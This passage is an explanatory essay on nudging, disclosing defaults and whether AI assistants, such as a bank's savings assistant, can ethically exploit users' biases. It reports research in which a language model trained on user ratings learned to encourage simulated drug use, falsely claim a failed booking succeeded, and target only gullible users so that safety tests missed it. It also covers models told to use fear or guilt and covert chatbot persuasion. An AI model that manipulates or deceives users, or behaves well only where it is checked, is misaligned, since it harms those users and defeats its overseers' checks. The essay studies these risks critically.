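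Participants may also have been trying to please the researchers. In the most common task, the default signs people up to answer extra questions without pay, and some disclosure messages stress how much this would help the research. *Survey Uptake Decisions with a Transparent Default*, a US government experiment by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, found that explaining a default made people more likely to agree to future surveys, but this was also a request for help. An explanation might affect an employee reading about a pension differently, because the employee isn't being asked for a favour.

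A default evidently doesn't need much secrecy to keep most people enrolled in a pension. The pension scheme Nest sends new members letters telling them how to leave, yet few new savers in Britain opt out. There is no secret version of the policy to compare this with, so we can't tell from the low opt-out rate whether the letters led anyone to leave.

### What secrecy has to justify

A benefit that an open method would also achieve can't justify keeping the method secret. Suppose an undisclosed default would bring 30 more employees in every 100 into a pension, and a disclosed one would bring in 25. An employer could cite only the extra five as a reason to hide the default, because the other 25 would also join if it were disclosed.

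Even those five may not all be worse off. Some may have read the explanation, thought about their debts and sensibly decided to leave. Others may be like the people in Arad and Rubinstein's study, who turned down something they wanted because they disliked the nudge. The employer would have to find out which group was larger before claiming that openness had deprived anyone of a benefit.

The table shows which methods seem likely to still work when people are told about them. The last four rows are inferences from how each method works, since these experiments didn't test them.

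| Method | Does it still work when people know about it? |
|---|---|
| Default | Usually, though Gråd and colleagues found a large drop |
| Placing healthy food prominently | Yes, in two field studies that Michaelsen reviews |
| Saying what most people do | Usually, though disclosure weakened it in an experiment with lotteries |
| Loss-framed payment | Probably, because participants already know the rule |
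| Quoting only the survival rate | Probably not, because a full explanation would include the death rate |
| Choosing an hour of low resistance | Probably less well, because the user could put off deciding |
| Subliminal image or lie | No |

Whether a method still works once people know about it depends partly on what they can do with that knowledge. A patient can turn "90% survive" into "10% die" in a moment, but an employee who knows about inertia still has to fill in the form. Bovens describes a case in which knowing about a bias is enough to change behaviour. People buying a new car tend to add an expensive radio that they would never consider buying the next day. When somebody points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, either by refusing the radio or by deciding that it would be worth the money the next day too.

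If an influence works only when it is kept secret, whoever uses it has to defend the secrecy as well as the influence. Ruth's lie about a dead schoolmate would not have worked if she had admitted it, but she can at least say that Paul's life was at risk and that honest reminders had failed. The savings assistant's designers could seldom offer a similar defense, particularly if they had never tried an open reminder.

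### What people say they accept

Most people approve of nudges in general. Bruns and colleagues cite surveys by Sunstein and the economist Lucia Reisch in which solid majorities of Americans and Europeans supported nudges. Sunstein, Reisch and Julius Rauber later surveyed eight more countries, including Brazil, China and Russia, and found strong majority support in all except Japan. People generally approved of nudges that promote health and safety, but in most of the democracies they were less willing to accept nudges that seemed to have an illegitimate purpose or to go against most citizens' interests.

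Approval also depends on who does the nudging. David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers reported in 2017 that Americans found the same kind of nudge more acceptable when the example came from politicians they supported. These surveys were mainly about governments, so they are a poor guide to how people would judge the same nudge from an AI system.

People tend to prefer methods they can see. In a survey that Michaelsen describes, Americans gave more support to telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan than to enrolling them by default. But the two policies differ in more than openness, because only the default decides for people who do nothing. In fairer tests, which compared the same default with and without an explanation for people making an actual choice, the explanation usually made little difference to how manipulative the default seemed.

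Feeling manipulated is a poor sign of hidden influence. In the UNICEF experiment, 51% of people with the undisclosed default thought it was an attempt to manipulate them, compared with 78% of those who got the moral question with an explanation. The default was the hardest of the three nudges to notice, and it drew the fewest complaints. A company that judged its methods by how many users felt manipulated might therefore prefer methods that users don't notice.

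Finding out about a nudge only afterwards can damage trust. In an experiment that Michaelsen ran with three colleagues, 415 people faced a default that committed them to an extra unpaid questionnaire. Those who learned about the default only after choosing lowered their ratings of the researchers by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as honesty. Those who had known from the start lowered theirs by only 0.10 points after a reminder. Only ten people changed their choice, so an organisation that looked only at behaviour would have missed the loss of trust.

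### Agreeing in advance

Hidden influence is easier to accept when the person has asked for it. Someone who sets the bedroom clock ten minutes fast hopes to be fooled in the morning. Bovens finds little to object to in people nudging themselves, for example by rearranging the fridge to help with a diet. He adds that such tricks work best when people forget, or nearly forget, that they set them up. A dieter who later takes the carrots without thinking still gets the result they chose when they rearranged the fridge.

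In a commitment contract, someone agrees in advance to a penalty for failing to do what they intend. A smoker might hand a friend £200 and get it back only after three months without a cigarette. The contract uses loss aversion, but the smoker knows the rule, the purpose and who holds the money. Employees who join Save More Tomorrow also commit in advance, though they can leave without a penalty.

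Such contracts are harder to judge when the person changes their mind. If the smoker begs for the £200 in the second week, the friend has to choose between what the smoker wanted when they made the deal and what they want now. Pettit's example of the locked cupboard suggests a compromise. The person can get the key back but has to wait a day for it, which lets them leave the arrangement but not in the middle of a craving.

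Bovens extends the argument to people who choose a partner partly because the partner will nudge them, or who take a job at an openly paternalistic company. He thinks they have little reason to complain if the healthy food is at the front. An election is different because a majority may vote for a government that nudges everyone, including people who voted against it. This is one reason he wants everyone to be able to spot each nudge, but that reason is weaker when everyone affected has agreed individually.

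Suppose a patient recovering from a knee operation knows that she gives up on exercises. She asks her physiotherapist to use whatever wording will keep her going, without explaining it each time. When he later says "You'll lose the progress you've made" instead of "You'll build on your progress", she doesn't notice that he is framing it as a loss, but she has agreed to this kind of method and knows who is using it and why. Explaining every sentence would defeat the purpose of her request.

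Her consent covers true statements that the physiotherapist words to motivate her, but not an invented story about a patient who never walked again, or pressure to buy extra sessions. It also doesn't remove Bovens's worry about monitoring, because she can't tell at the time whether he is keeping to the agreement. He could keep notes for her to read later, and ask at each check-up whether she wants him to continue.

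Consent to the use of a bias means little if the same bias produced it. A banking app could include an already ticked box saying that the user agrees to "personalised motivation", but many users would leave it ticked out of inertia. The user in the savings case agreed to even less, since they had installed the app for general help with money. A bank that wanted real permission would ask a plain yes-or-no question when the user was alert, and would say that the assistant may time its messages for when the user is least likely to object.

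## Can an AI system be relied on to use biases for its users' benefit?

An AI system can fail to use biases for its users' benefit even when its designers mean well. A system that learns from results will keep whatever raises the metric its designers chose, and exploiting a bias often does. Whether users gain depends on how closely that metric tracks their interests and on how the company running the system makes money. Experiments show that AI systems can change what people think and do, but the evidence on whether this leaves people better off is mixed.

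### How a system finds a bias that nobody told it about

A welfare proxy is a measurable stand-in for a person's good, such as money saved or reported satisfaction. Suppose a bank designs its savings assistant to increase how much each user saves each month. The assistant can choose from four wordings for its reminder, three times of day to send it and two preset transfer amounts, which makes 24 combinations. It tries each combination on some users, records how much they save, and then uses the combinations that lead to more saving more often.

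After a few months the system might send most reminders at ten at night, because 2% of users cancel the transfer after a late reminder and 3% after a morning one. Its records contain times and cancellations but nothing about tiredness. If late reminders work because tired people put up less resistance, the designers have built a system that relies on tiredness, though they may never have considered it. Late reminders could also work for a harmless reason, such as people checking their bank balance in the evening, and the cancellation figures would look the same.

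Language models can learn to manipulate users in a similar way when developers train them on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Without being told to manipulate anyone, the model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to abuse drugs, and to tell others that a failed booking had gone through, because those replies earned better ratings.

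In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked a handful of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. More safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

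Real users are more varied than simulated ones, and developers now train their models on much more than ratings. But if a company measures its users' welfare by asking how satisfied they are, it is using a signal much like the one in this experiment.

### Why the best-looking message disappoints

Chance alone can make a useless message look helpful. Suppose the bank tests ten messages that have zero benefit for users, and each test estimates the benefit with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The bank picks the message with the highest estimate, which on average is about 1.5. The chance that all ten estimates fall below zero is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the bank is almost certain to find a message that seems to work.

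Testing more messages makes the error larger. The best of 100 useless messages appears to yield about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. This is a particular problem for language models, which can write a new message for every user.

Larger tests make the error smaller. If the change in monthly saving varies between users with a standard deviation of £100, the average from a test on n users has an error of £100/√n. With 100 users per message, that is £10, and the best of ten useless messages appears to raise saving by about £15 a month. With 10,000 users per message, the apparent gain is only about £1.50. The bank can also retest the winning message on new users, and the false gain should disappear.

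Neither remedy helps if the bank is measuring the wrong thing. Write the measured effect of a message as

M = B + G

where B is what users really gain and G is everything else that moves the measure, such as users shifting money from savings accounts at other banks. Suppose that B averages zero across the possible messages and has a standard deviation of 1, and that G varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of s. If both follow the usual bell curve, a message with a measured effect of M has an expected true benefit of

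M / (1 + s²)

The table shows what happens when the bank picks the best of ten messages, even if it measures M without any random error.

| Spread of G (s) | Benefit the winner appears to have | Benefit it really has, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

As the proxy gets worse, the winning message looks better but does less good. It could even do harm if the messages that raise saving most are the ones that persuade people with credit card debt to save instead of paying it off.

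### When the company earns more from a worse choice

The bank in these examples wants its users to gain, but it may earn more from some savings products than from others. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) works out mathematically when a profit-seeking platform with better data helps its users and when it harms them.

In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price. Each product is good or bad, and the user learns which by using it. Some of the bad ones are "glossy", meaning that something about them, such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost, hides their faults for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and after that bad news about the product arrives at a rate γ. Someone who keeps using a glossy product from the start therefore takes an average of

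1/ρ + 1/γ

to discover that it is bad. If the gloss lasts two weeks on average and the bad news takes another two, the user finds out in about a month. If the gloss lasts ten years, the user may pay for a bad product for a decade.

Before AI, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can identify them from data on similar customers. The user's only bias is failing to realise that the platform can do this, so they infer nothing from which products it shows them.

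Suppose 50 out of 100 products are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad but not glossy. The user thinks each has a 50% chance of being good. A platform that can detect gloss can identify the 25 glossy products as bad and calculate that each of the other 75 has a 50/75, or 67%, chance of being good. It can use this information to steer the user away from the glossy products or towards them.

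When gloss fades quickly, a glossy product earns little before users give up on it. The platform earns more by guiding people to good products, and both it and its users gain from AI. When gloss lasts, the platform uses AI to push glossy products, which raises its profits but leaves users worse off than without AI. Offering more products then makes things worse for users, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), reaches the same conclusions.

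Long-term savings look like a bad case by this reasoning. An investment fund with high fees can seem fine for decades, while a budgeting app that keeps mislabelling the rent annoys its users within weeks. The model has only one platform, though, so users cannot leave for a more honest competitor. It also assumes the platform is run for profit, whereas a public pension provider with the same data might use it to warn people against expensive funds.

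### What trials of AI coaching and advice found

Researchers tested Flourish, an AI well-being app, by randomly giving 486 undergraduates at three US institutions either six weeks' access or a place on a waiting list, according to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that the app improved students' positive feelings and that loneliness fell faster among those who had it. Students on the waiting list got nothing, so part of the benefit may have come from the app's users expecting to feel better.

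A larger British trial found no lasting benefit from AI advice compared with talking to an AI about hobbies. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards and two to three weeks later.

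| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the AI's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being straight afterwards | Slightly lower than in the hobbies group | Slightly higher |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

People also weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and over 60% reported following advice that the researchers rated as high-stakes. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Users who got this personalized advice had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those who got impersonal advice, but were no better off than the people who had talked about hobbies.

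A developer who judged welfare by whether people followed advice would have counted the personal conversations as a success, because people followed the advice 16 percentage points more often than in the hobby chats. The measure of well-being showed no such success. But the trial covered a single short conversation and relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, so it can't rule out benefits from months of good coaching. It also found little sign of harm. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those before anyone saw them.

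Longer use doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found in a month-long trial that people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for most people to notice.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a change is good or bad. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a ten-day trial, run once with students and once with a national online sample, in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent finished less committed to their career plans. Some may have lost confidence in a good plan, while others may have spotted flaws in a bad one. A career coach trained to raise commitment would treat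 both as failures.

Time spent with a system is an even more doubtful proxy. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, slept better and were more satisfied with life after four weeks. The study had no control group, so they might have improved anyway. But how much they improved was unrelated to the number of messages, so a company has little reason to treat longer conversations as a sign that it is helping.

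AI can also help people by weakening a bias instead of using it, as Sunstein hopes his "choice engines" will. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios designed to trigger biases, such as sticking with a poor choice because of money already spent. AI advice reduced bias, but how much depended on the bias and on how the advice reached people.

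None of these trials tested savings advice or was designed to exploit biases for the user's good. But they do show that influencing people is much easier to do and to measure than benefiting them.

### Would users notice?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that users' complaints are enough to correct an AI system that has drifted away from their interests. The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to believe something false, adopt values that weren't their own, or act in ways they wouldn't endorse.

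Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

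The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that clashed with their values, and these users often said they regretted it. Users therefore seem to give low ratings only to mistakes they have noticed, and may even rate a conversation highly because of a mistake they haven't.

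This doesn't mean that training always makes the problem worse. Developers often train a "preference model" to score possible replies, then use the scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model was trained on people's preferences to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but that wasn't enough to steer it away from disempowering ones.

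People are also poor at spotting manipulation as it happens. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used tricks such as flattery and favouring certain brands. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Without help, they went along with 71.7% of the AI's slanted recommendations. A warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, though those who got it were no more likely to flag the messages themselves. A separate program that watches the conversation may therefore protect users better than asking them to stay alert.

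Using a system can also change how people judge it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It concludes that emotional support from AI was better only for people who chose it, but that the conversations shifted preferences even among people who hadn't chosen it. If users come to prefer an AI that isn't helping them more, their growing preference is weak evidence that it serves them well.

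### What happens when a model is told to manipulate

An AI system that gets good results without manipulation has less reason to use it. Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to test whether manipulation improves results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings for the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

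Participants first gave their opinion on a policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements. About a third then read cards with arguments for one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions not to deceive. The rest talked to a model with the same goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The researchers then asked for participants' opinions again and offered them a chance to act, for example by staking a small bonus on their chosen investments.

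| Topic | Talking to the model, compared with reading cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | More people strengthened their view, changed sides or staked money | More people strengthened their view, with no clear difference otherwise |
| Public policy | More people strengthened their view, changed sides or agreed to sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Health | Without instructions to manipulate, fewer people strengthened their view | More people changed sides |

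In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. An assistant told only to "get this user to save more" might therefore make some users feel guilty about money, even though its designers never asked for that.

Extra manipulation often made no difference to the outcome, which is more reassuring. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, so a system that learned from its results might drop those appeals. It might still not become honest, because casting doubt on people's surroundings and disparaging other groups were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and the model may have used different techniques on people who were already harder to persuade.

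The experiments can't show whether manipulation helps anyone, because the researchers chose which side the model argued for, regardless of what was good for the participant. None of the experiments tested a system that learns each user's weak moments over several months, as the savings assistant does.

### Training for long-term well-being

One way to make AI systems more reliable is to give them a better idea of what users want. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built an agent that looks for the motives behind people's behaviour. A student, for instance, may keep asking an AI to do her homework while also wanting to learn the subject. A system that copies her past behaviour will do the homework, but one that recognises her motive might set aside time for her to study. Twelve people let the agent observe their computer use for at least four days. They rated its suggestions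 as better at meeting their underlying needs than those of an agent without insights into their motives, and just as useful in the short term. The test was small, and the method requires people to let software watch almost everything they do on a computer.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider of language models offer at least one mode trained to aim for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would have to opt in, and could choose whether the model acts as a "concierge" that does as it is told, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. Whenever the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

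Developers would need new measures of success, and Anderson and colleagues suggest three that take very different amounts of work. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A harder option is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret.

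Asking users about regret comes closest to measuring what matters, but it makes the selection error worse. If only one user in 20 answers the follow-up, the random error in each estimate is about 4.5 (√20) times as large as if everyone had answered. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. A system trained to reduce regret could succeed by making people content with bad decisions, so developers would still need evidence that doesn't depend on how users feel, such as whether their debts have fallen.

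Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objection that their proposal is paternalistic. Somebody has to decide what counts as well-being, and a model that pushes back for the user's own good may impose its developer's values. They answer that users can choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and switch the mode off. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because "defaults, labels, and interface framing can still steer users", and want providers to audit those choices too. For instance, a provider could reorder the menu for randomly chosen users and count how many still pick the coach when it isn't at the top.

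## Does the defence of nudging carry over to AI systems?

The defence of nudging carries over well to AI tools that openly help people overcome a bias, but not to a system that learns each user's weak moments and acts on them. The designers of such a system could have chosen not to use that method, and its users can't decline what they haven't noticed. The system is also harder for outsiders to check than a pension default, though audits could make the difference smaller.

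### What a choice engine does

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024; final version 2025) uses the term "choice engine" for an AI-powered tool that helps people choose by supplying information and correcting for biases. For example, if someone wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, the choice engine recommends a few that fit. It could also catch mistakes, such as by pointing out that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years.

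Sunstein's main argument for choice engines is that people differ. A pension default treats all employees alike. It may do nothing for those who gain from the pension, because they would have joined anyway, and it may harm others who stay in out of inertia. A tool with more information about each employee could enrol only those likely to benefit.

How much this helps depends on how often the tool is right. Take the imaginary default that moved 40 workers into a pension, where 30 gained £200 each and ten with credit card debt lost £400 each, a total gain of £2,000. Suppose a choice engine instead enrols only the workers it expects to gain, and judges a share a of each group correctly. The total becomes

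a × 30 × £200 − (1 − a) × 10 × £400 = £10,000a − £4,000

At 90% accuracy, the workers gain £5,000 in total. At 60%, they gain £2,000, the same as if everyone were enrolled, and below 60% enrolling everyone is better. Sunstein warns that a tool relying on a few simple facts such as age and income might be as crude as the policy it replaced.

Sunstein also stresses that people keep the final choice. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he links this to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly because individuals know things that outsiders don't. He thinks a choice engine can respect that freedom, since it can adapt to what each person cares about and still let them ignore its advice.

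### Correcting a bias or exploiting it

A tool corrects a bias when it reduces the bias's effect on the user's decision, and exploits a bias when it relies on the bias to produce the decision. The table shows how a savings assistant could do each. The user may end up with the same savings either way.

| Tendency | Correcting it | Exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Ask the user to say yes or no to a monthly transfer | Preset the transfer and count on the user leaving it alone |
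| Present bias | Show what the savings would be worth in ten years | Take the money from a future pay rise that doesn't feel real yet |
| Loss aversion | State what the user gains by saving and what they give up | Mention only what they lose by cancelling |
| Giving in when tired | Suggest deciding in the morning | Send the reminder late at night |

Sunstein's case is strongest for correcting people's biases. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his book on manipulation (Sunstein, 2025), presents choice engines as a way to help people overcome their biases, but some of the tools it describes would also use those biases. Some would set defaults, which work partly through inertia. Others would make an employee click several times to choose a pension with high fees, which works because people avoid effort. Sunstein calls helpful designs of this kind "light patterns", in contrast to dark patterns.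 Since the two differ only in whether the customer benefits, anyone who approves of light patterns as such has accepted the paternalistic exception.

Designers may be tempted to exploit people's biases when correcting them doesn't work. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel savings as worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price. Buyers hardly changed their choices when the stated fuel economy was corrected, so a tool that preselected the efficient car might influence them much more than one that only displayed the right figures. Other researchers he cites found that buyers pay close attention to petrol prices, which suggests that some had little bias to correct. A designer who treated those buyers' choices as mistakes would be overriding what they wanted.

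A dishonest designer could use the same knowledge against people. In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It listed ten techniques, including an extended test drive so that customers would start to feel the car was theirs. He therefore wants legal safeguards, such as limits on hidden fees.

### Could the designers have avoided it?

Libertarian paternalists would begin their defence of the bank's savings assistant by saying that somebody has to set a default. They could add that every reminder must have some wording and arrive at some time.

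But the bank didn't have to find out when each user was weakest. It did so by recording months of responses and having the system search them for patterns. It could instead have sent every reminder at noon, or let users pick the time.

The bank might reply that, now it has the data, sending the reminder at noon would be just as deliberate and would lead to less saving. But the extra cancellations after a daytime reminder would come from people who cancel when alert but not when tired. Their daytime decision is the better guide to what they think is good for them, so the bank can't easily defend the late reminder as helping them do what they want.

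The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that nudging is inevitable, even without AI. He accepts that every choice comes in some frame, but says that many equivalent frames produce about the same result and that researchers have to work hard to find ones that don't. He objects to Sunstein's counting even a steep hill or a full moon as choice architecture, saying we might as well call uncharted parts of the Amazon "garden architecture". People get tired at night whether or not anyone plans it, but it isn't inevitable that a bank will take advantage of their tiredness.

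### Can people decline what they don't notice?

The savings assistant's users can cancel the transfer, but they can't tell the assistant to stop choosing its moment, because they don't know it is doing so.

Labelling the assistant as AI wouldn't solve this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI, while others saw the label and a notice that it was trying to persuade them. Only the notice made people more aware of persuasion, and it made the chatbot 6.66 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale than it was with the label alone.

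Not everyone took the notice in. Of those who received it, 79.1% remembered it, while 1.4% of those who saw only the label wrongly thought they had seen such a notice. If the notice affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was

6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) = 8.57 points

Most experiments on defaults found that telling people about the default made little difference to its effect. This chatbot's influence seems to have depended more on people not realising what it was doing. If the savings assistant's reminders work the same way, the freedom to cancel protects its users less than it protects members of a pension scheme, unless the assistant states what it is trying to do.

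Covert persuasion can also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36.

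The covert chatbot's main difficulty was getting to the subject of basic income, which never came up for 40% of its users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. A savings assistant wouldn't have this difficulty, because its users come to it about money. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour social media, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with people whose chatbot gave a balanced view. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101.

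People may also gradually lose the ability to use their right to opt out well. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that someone who lets a choice engine make one decision after another stops practising the judgement needed to overrule it. He cites a study in which high-school students scored 48% higher on practice work when they used ChatGPT, but 17% lower in exams without it. The comparison is imperfect because practice work is meant to help students learn, while most people buying a car just want one to drive. McCord's argument is stronger for everyday spending, where people make similar decisions every week and could get better at them.

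### One rule or a different message for everyone

A pension default is a single rule, so a journalist or trade union can read "3% of pay unless you opt out" and know how the scheme treats every employee. But someone who reads one user's messages from the savings assistant learns very little about what it sends to anyone else.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described this difference by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump is the same for every driver, including one in an ambulance. Google Maps gives each driver different directions and changes them as the car moves and traffic builds up. Yeung calls this personalised, constantly updated steering a "hypernudge".

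In a hypernudge, data about users has three uses. The system changes what a person sees next based on what they have just done. The company can store the data and reuse it elsewhere. The system also uses patterns across the whole population to refine how it treats each individual. In the savings app, a user who cancels after a morning reminder might get the next one at night, and customers with similar habits might then start getting late reminders too.

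Constant adjustment isn't objectionable in itself. A navigation app that recalculates after a wrong turn makes up for the driver's ignorance of the roads, and the driver finds out on arrival whether it worked. Yeung grants that systems that keep adjusting are less blunt than a speed hump, which slows every vehicle alike. She worries more about the power they give companies, which can influence millions of people at once through algorithms that few outsiders can understand and that the companies often protect as trade secrets.

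Yeung also doubts that asking users to accept terms and conditions is enough, and cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She thinks deceiving users requires separate and specific permission, even when they have really consented to sharing their data. For example, a customer who lets a bank analyse their spending hasn't agreed to let it work out what time of day they are easiest to persuade.

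Personalisation also makes it harder for people to object together. Koralus says that if one person sees warnings about sugar and another doesn't, they "lack a shared experience" from which to criticise the policy. In the extreme case, everyone would get a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as pointless as a cookie banner.

### AI that asks questions

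Koralus argues more broadly that nudging by AI threatens people's autonomy, by which he means ownership of their own judgements. An employer can nudge a few decisions, but an AI system could nudge any decision that people bring to it. People also discover what they value partly by making decisions, so a system that filters their options may shape the standards by which they later judge it. Koralus fears that nudging on this scale could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

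Koralus adds that steering can leave people unable to adapt. Workers with final-salary pensions rarely had to plan for retirement, so it was sensible to accept whatever their employer provided. Once those pensions became less common, the same habit could leave workers short of money. Automatic enrolment in an index fund may suit workers now, but he asks whether it will leave them any better prepared for the next change.

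Koralus's alternative is an AI system that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions that matter and lets the student answer them without pushing a particular conclusion. The aim is for the person to reach a judgement that they would still hold after considering a reasonable range of further questions. Koralus gives the example of a hungry customer in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables, and would have chosen the same after careful thought. A banner advertising the day's most popular dish might make the customer switch for fear of missing out, and few people would defend that as a good reason to choose a dish.

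A savings assistant of this kind would ask whether the user had debts, what the money was for and how soon they might need it. The assistant would have done its job even if the user then decided to save less, or not at all.

Koralus weakens his case when he cites research that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias, since nudges that hardly work can't damage autonomy much. His worry is more convincing for defaults, whose effects can be large, and for a system that influences so many decisions that small effects add up.

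Asking questions may also not be enough for people who procrastinate. Someone can work out how much to save and never set up the transfer. The assistant could offer to set it up as soon as the user has decided, which saves effort without exploiting a bias. Questions can also be manipulative, as Koralus acknowledges. For example, "How would you cope if you lost your job tomorrow?" is a fair question during the day but may mainly frighten someone who is asked it at midnight.

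### Audits, goals and tailored advice

Defenders of AI nudging can reply that an AI system is easier to check than a human salesperson because of its records. A bank can store every message the system sends, along with the time it was sent and the data the system used. An auditor with access to those records could find patterns that no single customer would see.

The auditor would need a large enough sample. Suppose the system treats 2% of users badly and everyone else well, much as one model did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. If the auditor reads the messages of n randomly chosen users, the chance of missing every affected user is 0.98^n, which is 67% for 20 users and below 2% for 200. But a reminder sent at ten at night looks harmless in any one customer's records, so the auditor would also have to compare customers, or ask the bank to send some reminders at random times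 and see what changed.

Another reply is that users can set the goals. *Second-order agency*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a talk in which Sunstein argues that people may deliberately hand over decisions they find burdensome. A user who tells the assistant to pay off a credit card before saving anything has more say than an employee whose pension contribution rate is preset.

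McCord objects that the system still has to decide which of the user's choices are mistakes. If someone who asked for help with saving spends £80 on a concert, the assistant must treat it either as a lapse or as a change of mind. It can ask the user which it was, provided the designers haven't rewarded it only for higher savings. A user who sets a goal also hasn't given the assistant permission to use every possible method of reaching it.

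Finally, defenders can say that personalisation spares people whom a mass default would harm. This is a powerful reply, but it supports only some kinds of personalisation. To work out whether a worker would do better to pay off a debt than join a pension, a choice engine needs data on the worker's debts, pay and plans, but not on when the worker is tired. A bank could tailor its advice to each customer's finances, send it to all of them at noon, and still achieve most of the benefit that Sunstein hopes for.

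### The covert experiment on Reddit

One case gives some idea of how people react when they learn that AI has been secretly influencing them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers didn't tell the people they replied to that AI had written the comments.

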